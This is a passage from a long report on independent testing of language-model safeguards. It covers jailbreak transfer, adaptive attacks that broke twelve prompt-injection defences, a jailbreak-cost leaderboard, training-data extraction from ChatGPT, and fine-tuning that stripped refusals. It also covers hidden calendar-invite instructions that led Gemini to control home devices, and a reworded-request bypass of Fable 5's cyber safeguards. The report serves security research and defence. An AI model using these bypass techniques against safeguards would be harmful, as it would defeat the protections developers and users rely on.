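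An outsider who wants attacks that transfer should therefore develop them on the most robust open model they can run. *ContextualJailbreak* likewise recommends larger open models as stand-ins for closed ones. Success rates don't carry over. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Search algorithms have transferred better. *Claudini*'s, for example, carried over from small models to a hardened model with 70 billion parameters.

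Any claim about a closed model still needs a test on that model. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, using only the model's outputs, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate, and the version of TAP built to work across tasks found at least one successful injection for 30% of the task combinations.

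### When the open model is the product

Whether findings transfer to other models is irrelevant when the open model is the one people use. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded file or force users to run it with a classifier, so it is especially important to make the model hard to retrain for harmful purposes and to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

Refusal training alone offers little protection. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish says that Meta put a huge effort into Llama 2's safety training. *BadLlama* (2023), by Ladish's team, reports undoing that training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities.

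Researchers have since tried to make safeguards survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training and adjusted the parameters so that the safeguard would hold afterwards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that changing details of the fine-tuning, such as its settings or random seed, was sometimes enough to break a defence that had looked durable. A real attacker can choose those details freely, so a convincing test has to vary them widely. Outside researchers can run such tests with only the weights and modest computing power, whereas a defence's inventors have little incentive to keep looking for settings that break it.

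*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, took the other approach. The researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as earlier defences added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

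Filtering has an advantage over refusal training because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The defence is therefore strongest when the information is hard to find elsewhere. It is unclear how well filtering would work for subjects such as hacking, where the dangerous material overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Testing this would again require the expensive step of training matched models with and without the filtered text.

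### Whether larger models are more robust

Zico Kolter, another co-author of the 2023 transfer study and a member of OpenAI's board, said in a June 2026 Latent Space interview, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, that models have not traditionally become safer just by getting bigger. This is hard to test with closed models because companies seldom publish model sizes, and a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in its safety training as well. In the Gray Swan competition, more capable models had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have been due to chance.

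Models in an open family such as Pythia differ mainly in size. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the nonprofit FAR.AI fine-tuned Pythia models of different sizes for simple tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review was positive. It then added ten tokens to the end of each text to try to make the model give the wrong label. The added tokens did not change the correct label, so the researchers could count failures without a judge.

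Larger models were somewhat more robust before any defensive training, but the trend was noisy. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier checkpoint, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. A researcher would therefore learn very little from comparing one small model with one large one. FAR.AI could discover this only because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints.

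The trend became much clearer with adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, and repeat. FAR.AI did this with models from about 7 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger models learned faster and ended up more robust, including against a stronger attack than any they had trained on. After ten rounds of training on film reviews, an attack with three times as many search steps succeeded less than 20% of the time against larger models but still around 50% of the time against smaller ones.

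A round of training costs more for a larger model, though, so comparing models after the same number of rounds does not compare them at the same budget. FAR.AI acknowledges that smaller models would have to be trained for many more rounds before anyone could conclude that they can't catch up for the same money. The results on labelling spam also may not apply to models that write free text or operate tools. An academic group could study either question with public models if it ran enough seeds and checkpoints to separate the effect of size from chance.

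## Checking a robustness claim with independent attacks

Suppose an academic group reports that its published defence blocked all 100 jailbreaks in a public collection. The true success rate for attacks of that kind may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the group can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

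The limit applies only to attacks like the 100 in the collection, not to new ones written by an attacker who has studied the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried AgentDojo's standard injection on an agent running GPT-5 Mini in 80 test cases, and it never worked. By the rule of three, its true success rate is below about 4%. They then used a program that could make up to 800 attempts at each case and learn from its failures, and it succeeded in 75% of the cases.

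### The lesson from image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers follow, which made the inputs that fooled the model harder to find but did not remove them. For example, a defence might round off pixel values so that a tiny change to the image seems to have no effect. The usual attack then stalls, and the defence looks strong until someone attacks again using a smooth approximation of the rounding.

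Two years later, many defenders were testing their own work with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had all tried this. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

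The same thing happened with a language model, R2D2, which had been trained against GCG suffixes. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples. They reached a 100% attack success rate on it, as judged by GPT-4.

### Six steps for testing a defence

One example is MELON, a 2025 defence against prompt injection. It runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. MELON flags any tool call the agent makes both times, because it probably came from hidden text and not from the user. Unless another model is named, the MELON results below are those of Nasr and colleagues for an agent running Llama-3.3 70B.

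1. Restate the threat. The tester writes down what the attacker controls, what the attacker can see and what counts as success. With MELON, the attacker controls some text that the agent reads, and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The tester also has to decide whether the attacker knows how MELON works.

2. Reproduce the defender's result. Otherwise, a higher success rate later on might come from a difference in the set-up and not from a better attack. AgentDojo's standard injection worked 35% of the time without MELON and 23% with it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the rate from 30% to zero, so a tester who tried only Gemini would have come away with a much better impression.

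3. Adapt the attack to the defence. A search program that knew nothing about MELON reached 76%, because some of its injections happened to work only in the normal run. When the researchers gave it full knowledge of MELON, it quickly learned to write such injections on purpose and reached 95%.

4. Raise the budget. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first try and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone. A sensible place to stop is where extra attempts no longer help, which for Nasr and colleagues' search program was usually after 100 to 200 queries.

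5. Verify successes by hand. An attack algorithm looks for whatever raises its score, including mistakes in the scoring. Against StruQ, a defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions, one algorithm discovered that repeating a string many times earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks manually.

6. Report the cost of the attack and the cost of the defence. The median successful attack took 13 queries with MELON and 14 without it, so MELON did almost nothing to slow the attacker down. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but MELON has to run the model twice. For a defence against jailbreaks, the tester would also report how often it refuses harmless requests.

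### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

MELON was one of twelve defences in the study, which Nasr and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four use a separate classifier. The last two, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the twelve originally had reported attack success rates near zero.

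The researchers attacked the defences in four ways. They used gradients against only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds at a time. The researchers updated the model's parameters along the way, so it became better at attacking that particular defence. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising injections while a second model rated the results. The fourth attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

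The table gives the search results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of standard injection | Success of search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
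| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time against this hardened model, which *Claudini*'s algorithms also broke. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist them. It also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

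PIGuard held up best in the table, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Results also depended on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but that drop seems inconsistent with their conclusion. They expect that a bigger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

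People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them often attempted the same scenario, while the program had one run at each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

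### What "independent" means

Nine of the fourteen authors worked for frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), according to the USENIX listing. The rest were at ETH Zurich, Northeastern University and two smaller companies. Some authors had connections to the defences they tested. Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind, who ran the search attack, had co-written the StruQ paper. The study credits Prompt Sandwiching to Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the human competition, and Model Armor is a Google product. All three defences did badly, so these connections don't seem to have made the tests easier.

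A connection between a defence's developers and the researchers attacking it is more of a concern when the defence goes untested. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Five of the study's authors had co-written the CaMeL paper. They had a good reason for the omission, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where nothing the agent reads can change the plan. They also point out that such defences work for only a limited set of tasks, and recommend testing them in scenarios where the plan does depend on what the agent reads. An academic with no connection to CaMeL would be well placed to do that.

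The most important consideration is whether the tester has a stake in the result. An OpenAI employee has little to lose if a university's defence fails, so most of the twelve tests were independent. The same testers couldn't independently judge their own employers' safeguards. Other people also need to be able to repeat the test. The reinforcement-learning attack started from a closed model with no safety training, and most academics can't get access to such a model.

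Relatively few people seem to do this work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the last two. More academics could do it, since many defences come with public code and the search attack needs only a model's outputs.

### How long a jailbreak takes

There is seldom any doubt that a deployed product can be jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Some of these systems were far harder to break than others, which a yes-or-no result would not show.

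Davies, who works at the institute, compared models by how long his team took to break them. The team broke one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, and the team had to invent a new attack. The time also varies by subject. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

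Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and one reason is that it depends on the team as well as the safeguard. His colleagues are experts with two years of practice, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. His colleagues also keep improving, so if they became better attackers in the six months between the two tests, the 40-fold difference understates how much the safeguards improved. But the institute also reports its attacks to developers and helps fix the weaknesses it finds. A developer that has worked closely with the institute may have become especially good at stopping this one team, and an attacker with different methods might need less time.

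### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, which also does red-teaming (authorised attacks) for leading AI companies, estimates the cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report behind its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team ran the attacks through the developers' ordinary APIs, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

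Most attacks were tested on only 8 requests in each domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on a set of 24, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 were tested on all 72. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
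|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two prices come from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then probably fewer than 3 in every 1,000 are, and someone searching at random should expect to pay for hundreds of candidates before finding one. FAR.AI gives the same lower limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where it found no universal jailbreaks either. The $14,000 therefore reflects how much FAR.AI searched, and the real cost for Fable 5 or Sol could be far higher. (FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That overstates the result, given the biology finding.)

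The lower prices also depend on how FAR.AI calculates them. Dividing the money spent on Grok's cyber tests by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives $24 each. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants just one universal jailbreak, tries each candidate on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. That estimate, which counts near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery, is $206. It rises to $954 if the attacker skips the 8-request check. All three figures leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. Expertise changes the price too, since the red-teamer's attacks on Grok were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal.

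FAR.AI got the same ranking of models each time it varied the assumptions in its calculations, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. F5, a security company, got a similar result with different tools. In its monthly report *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

FAR.AI checked its automated graders against human labels on 600 answers. The graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the number counted. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a developer could rank higher by blocking more legitimate questions about biology or computer security.

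### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the standard is strong evidence of a fixable weakness, since other developers already stop the same attacks with publicly described methods.

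Passing the test is weaker evidence, as FAR.AI acknowledges, because the test excluded every attack that learns from the model's responses. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break defences that had stopped fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left them out because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, but plan to add them in later versions.

A pass also applies only to the version FAR.AI tested. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the model returned worldwide on 1 July, with the jailbreak fixed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

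### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

Defenders can object that real attackers don't have unlimited time and money. Nasr and colleagues did assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they let the search program see each classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume a powerful attacker for this reason. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with encryption, but not if a cluster of chips can break it in a day.

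Their measurements are a better answer to the objection than the principle is. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 queries with Spotlighting as the defence and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These figures exclude the cases where the search failed, but they show that many of the successful attacks took so few queries that an attacker with limited resources could have run them.

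The objection is stronger for deployed products, where a developer can ban an account after a few suspicious requests. Few people who want to misuse a chatbot could put in 7 hours of expert work. The UK AI Security Institute argues that even a temporary obstacle helps because it gives governments and others time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

However, the first attacker may do most of the work. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer fixes it, and the institute's 10-minute success came from one of these public attacks. A researcher who claims that a defence is robust should therefore test it against the strongest attacker they can find. If they claim only that the defence makes misuse harder, they should measure how much effort the first successful attack takes and how much it takes someone else to reuse it.

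## Flaws outsiders found in deployed chatbots and how developers responded

When outsiders find a flaw in a deployed chatbot, the developer has to decide what to change, and it may block the reported attack without removing the underlying weakness. The models in the first three cases below are long out of date, but developers still face that choice.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from, which can include private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how to extract some of this memorised text from ChatGPT. Seven of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and the others were at universities. The team had the same access as any paying customer and spent about $200 on queries.

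Earlier attacks had recovered almost no memorised text from ChatGPT, probably because its training as an assistant kept it in a conversational style. The researchers found a prompt that made it drop that style and produce web-like text. It then produced memorised passages 150 times as often as it normally did.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers also had to prove that the model had memorised a passage and not made it up. They merged several public web datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for word-for-word matches with the model's output. They confirmed more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT this way, at a cost of about two cents each, and estimated that they could recover over ten times as many with a bigger budget. They could check directly how well extraction attacks worked on fully open models such as Pythia.

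The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July 2023. In early August, several other people came across the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but none of them realised that the strange text was training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August and gave the company 90 days before publishing.

After the 90 days, Nasr and colleagues considered it safe to publish, and said the attack had worked on no other production model they tried. But blocking one prompt leaves the memorised text in the model's parameters, where a different prompt might reach it. Two years later, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to drift in the same way, though GPT-5-mini could not. The researchers did not try to extract any data.

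### The final layer of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a customer's access to work out parameters that OpenAI keeps secret. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The team recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also spent under $200 to find the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent its place in the text, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

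The attack relies on linear algebra. A model's last step turns its h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, W is the final layer's l × h table of parameters, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary size l is much larger than the width h. In the LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192, so each z has 32,000 entries but can vary in only h independent ways. Once someone has h lists of scores from different prompts, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones, so counting the independent lists gives the width. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's actual width.

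OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it also let customers adjust the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores.

The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, including Google's own PaLM 2. OpenAI approved the extraction from its models in advance and helped confirm that it had worked. Outsiders couldn't have confirmed this themselves, because only OpenAI knew the true values. The researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

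The companies restricted the information that exposed the flaw, but the flaw remains because any model built this way still has the same geometry. Restricting the information is probably sturdier than blocking a prompt, since it also hinders variants of the attack, but it may deprive honest researchers of useful information.

### Safety training lost through a fine-tuning service

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service upload examples and can use the retrained model without seeing its parameters. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues from Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM Research tested how fine-tuning affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The only setting they controlled was the number of passes over the data.

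Fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. A developer could respond by screening the data customers upload. The researchers anticipated this and tried another ten examples, none of them explicitly harmful, which also removed most of the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets weakened the safety training too, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for schools could therefore lose some of the original safeguards without intending to or noticing.

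Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them in October 2023. They wrote only that the findings might help the company improve the service later, and they released their code. Screening uploads would deal with the first set of examples but perhaps do little about the others. The same experiments worked on Llama 2, so the underlying weakness was not specific to OpenAI.

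### Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation

By 2025, chatbots could read a user's email and operate devices in the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Two of the researchers were academics, at Tel Aviv University and the Technion, and the third worked for the security company SafeBreach. They used only their own Gemini accounts and needed no special hardware. An attacker would have to send the victim an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document containing hidden instructions, then wait for the victim to ask Gemini about it.

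The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or leaked emails. In others, it streamed video of the user through Zoom, opened the windows of the user's flat or turned on the boiler. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk.

They reported all this to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, with videos, and contacted Google employees to get the report noticed. Google asked for 90 days and met them online in March. Its statement for the paper, sent in June, thanked them, described the techniques as "theoretical" and listed the defences it had deployed: more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions.

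Nassi and colleagues estimated that such defences would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The confirmations are a good idea because they limit the damage even when an injection works. But Gemini still has to read text written by strangers, so prompt injection remains possible. Google said it had validated the new defences through internal testing. Outside researchers could usefully test them with adaptive attacks, which have beaten similar classifiers.

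### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, while Fable 5 was released for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable's safeguards passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told ITPro that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

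Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon was not a typical outsider, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and belonged to Glasswing. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who describes the tests in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable for a security review of open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused, but it fixed the code when they asked for that instead. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. The bypass itself required no specialised tools or privileged access to Fable.

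Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent about the jailbreak and his worries over every company's frontier models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

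The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody.

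### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic responded that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow because it unlocked one kind of task rather than a wide range of attacks. It also said that the vulnerabilities Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that nobody could release a frontier model if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

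The later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic reran the tests and found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The company set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak only got responses to requests within that margin.

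The company ran these tests on its own product, but people outside it reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Moussouris considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work.

The tests show that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, but not how much the same technique could have extracted from Fable on harder code, where the model is better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but a convincing test of that claim would use vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. The exploit code is also more awkward for Anthropic than its first statement suggested, because the company later included exploit development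 in a published list of what Fable's classifiers should block.

### The government's argument

In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official also told Axios that no other model on the market reached Mythos's level. On this view, a flaw in the most capable model's safeguards could allow more misuse than a flaw in a weaker model's, so it matters little that weaker models can reproduce one demonstration.

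Officials had worried about Mythos before Fable existed. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. They also report, from the same source, that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

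Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that the company's first position was "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The company had told the government about the launch several times before it happened, and says it received approval.

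In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and confirmed that there was no interagency review. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how concerns about the safeguards alone could have justified the recall. The worries about who was using Mythos were more serious, but they were a better reason to control Mythos than to withdraw Fable.

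### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a similar problem, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, who need to fix bugs and check that the repairs work.

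On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

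The classifier fixed this particular flaw, but Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests support Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks but provide little evidence about narrow ones.

### Who found the flaws and who could fix them

Researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT for two hundred dollars in fees and removed a model's refusals for twenty cents. These figures exclude salaries, and the people involved were often among the most experienced in the field. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, for example, worked on both the training-data attack and the final-layer attack. The cases also include only attacks that succeeded and became known, so they don't show how often cheap attempts fail. They do show that outsiders can look for flaws in a product without special access.

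Outside researchers could suggest defences, but only OpenAI could change its API, and only Anthropic could retrain a classifier in front of Fable. None of the repairs the companies described changed the model's own knowledge. OpenAI and Google restricted what the API revealed, Google added checks around its assistant, and Anthropic trained a separate model to detect one behaviour. Developers can deploy such measures quickly, but each one covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did under government orders, stops all attacks but also all legitimate use.

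Many of these people were outsiders only in a loose sense. Most of the researchers on the two studies that extracted secrets from OpenAI's models came from Google DeepMind, and the Fable finding came from an investor and business partner. Such companies can pay skilled staff to attack someone else's product, but they may have reasons to play up what they find or to keep quiet about flaws their own products share. The final-layer study avoided the second problem by including Google's own PaLM 2. Academics did the fine-tuning and calendar studies with colleagues from industry, which suggests universities can still find important flaws in products without a developer's help.

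### Does publication help attackers?

Publishing an attack informs criminals as well as defenders. Anthropic cites the usual argument from software security that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. But its draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats a technique as more dangerous once it is public. The two positions are compatible if a repair is available. A software company can usually patch a specific bug, but a jailbreak may exploit a general tendency that nobody knows how to remove, in which case publication helps attackers for longer.

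Keeping a flaw quiet doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. Other people found the ChatGPT behaviour within a month of its discovery by Nasr and colleagues, who argued that publishing would warn people against using language models with private data. The case for publishing the fine-tuning study is less clear, because its code made a very cheap attack easier to repeat and the researchers could not point to a complete fix. But customers needed to know that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, and anyone could already retrain Llama 2.

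Researchers can publish a finding without publishing everything needed to repeat it. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. The researchers told Cohere and OpenAI over a month in advance. They described the result but released neither the copies nor the training code, and offered other researchers access on request. This makes the result slower to check, but it is reasonable while the flaw remains unfixed.

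Withholding a report altogether has drawbacks too. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls on Fable. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. They judged it from her description and Anthropic's, while officials relied on a document that almost nobody else could check. A version with the sensitive details removed would have let other experts test whether the technique gave attackers anything new.

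## How software security divides the search for flaws between vendors and outsiders

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the Fable jailbreak privately, which is how security researchers usually report bugs in ordinary software. Software vendors have shared the search for flaws with outsiders for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have measured some of what each side contributes. AI developers are now copying parts of this system, although jailbreaks differ from software bugs in several ways.

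### Who looks for flaws

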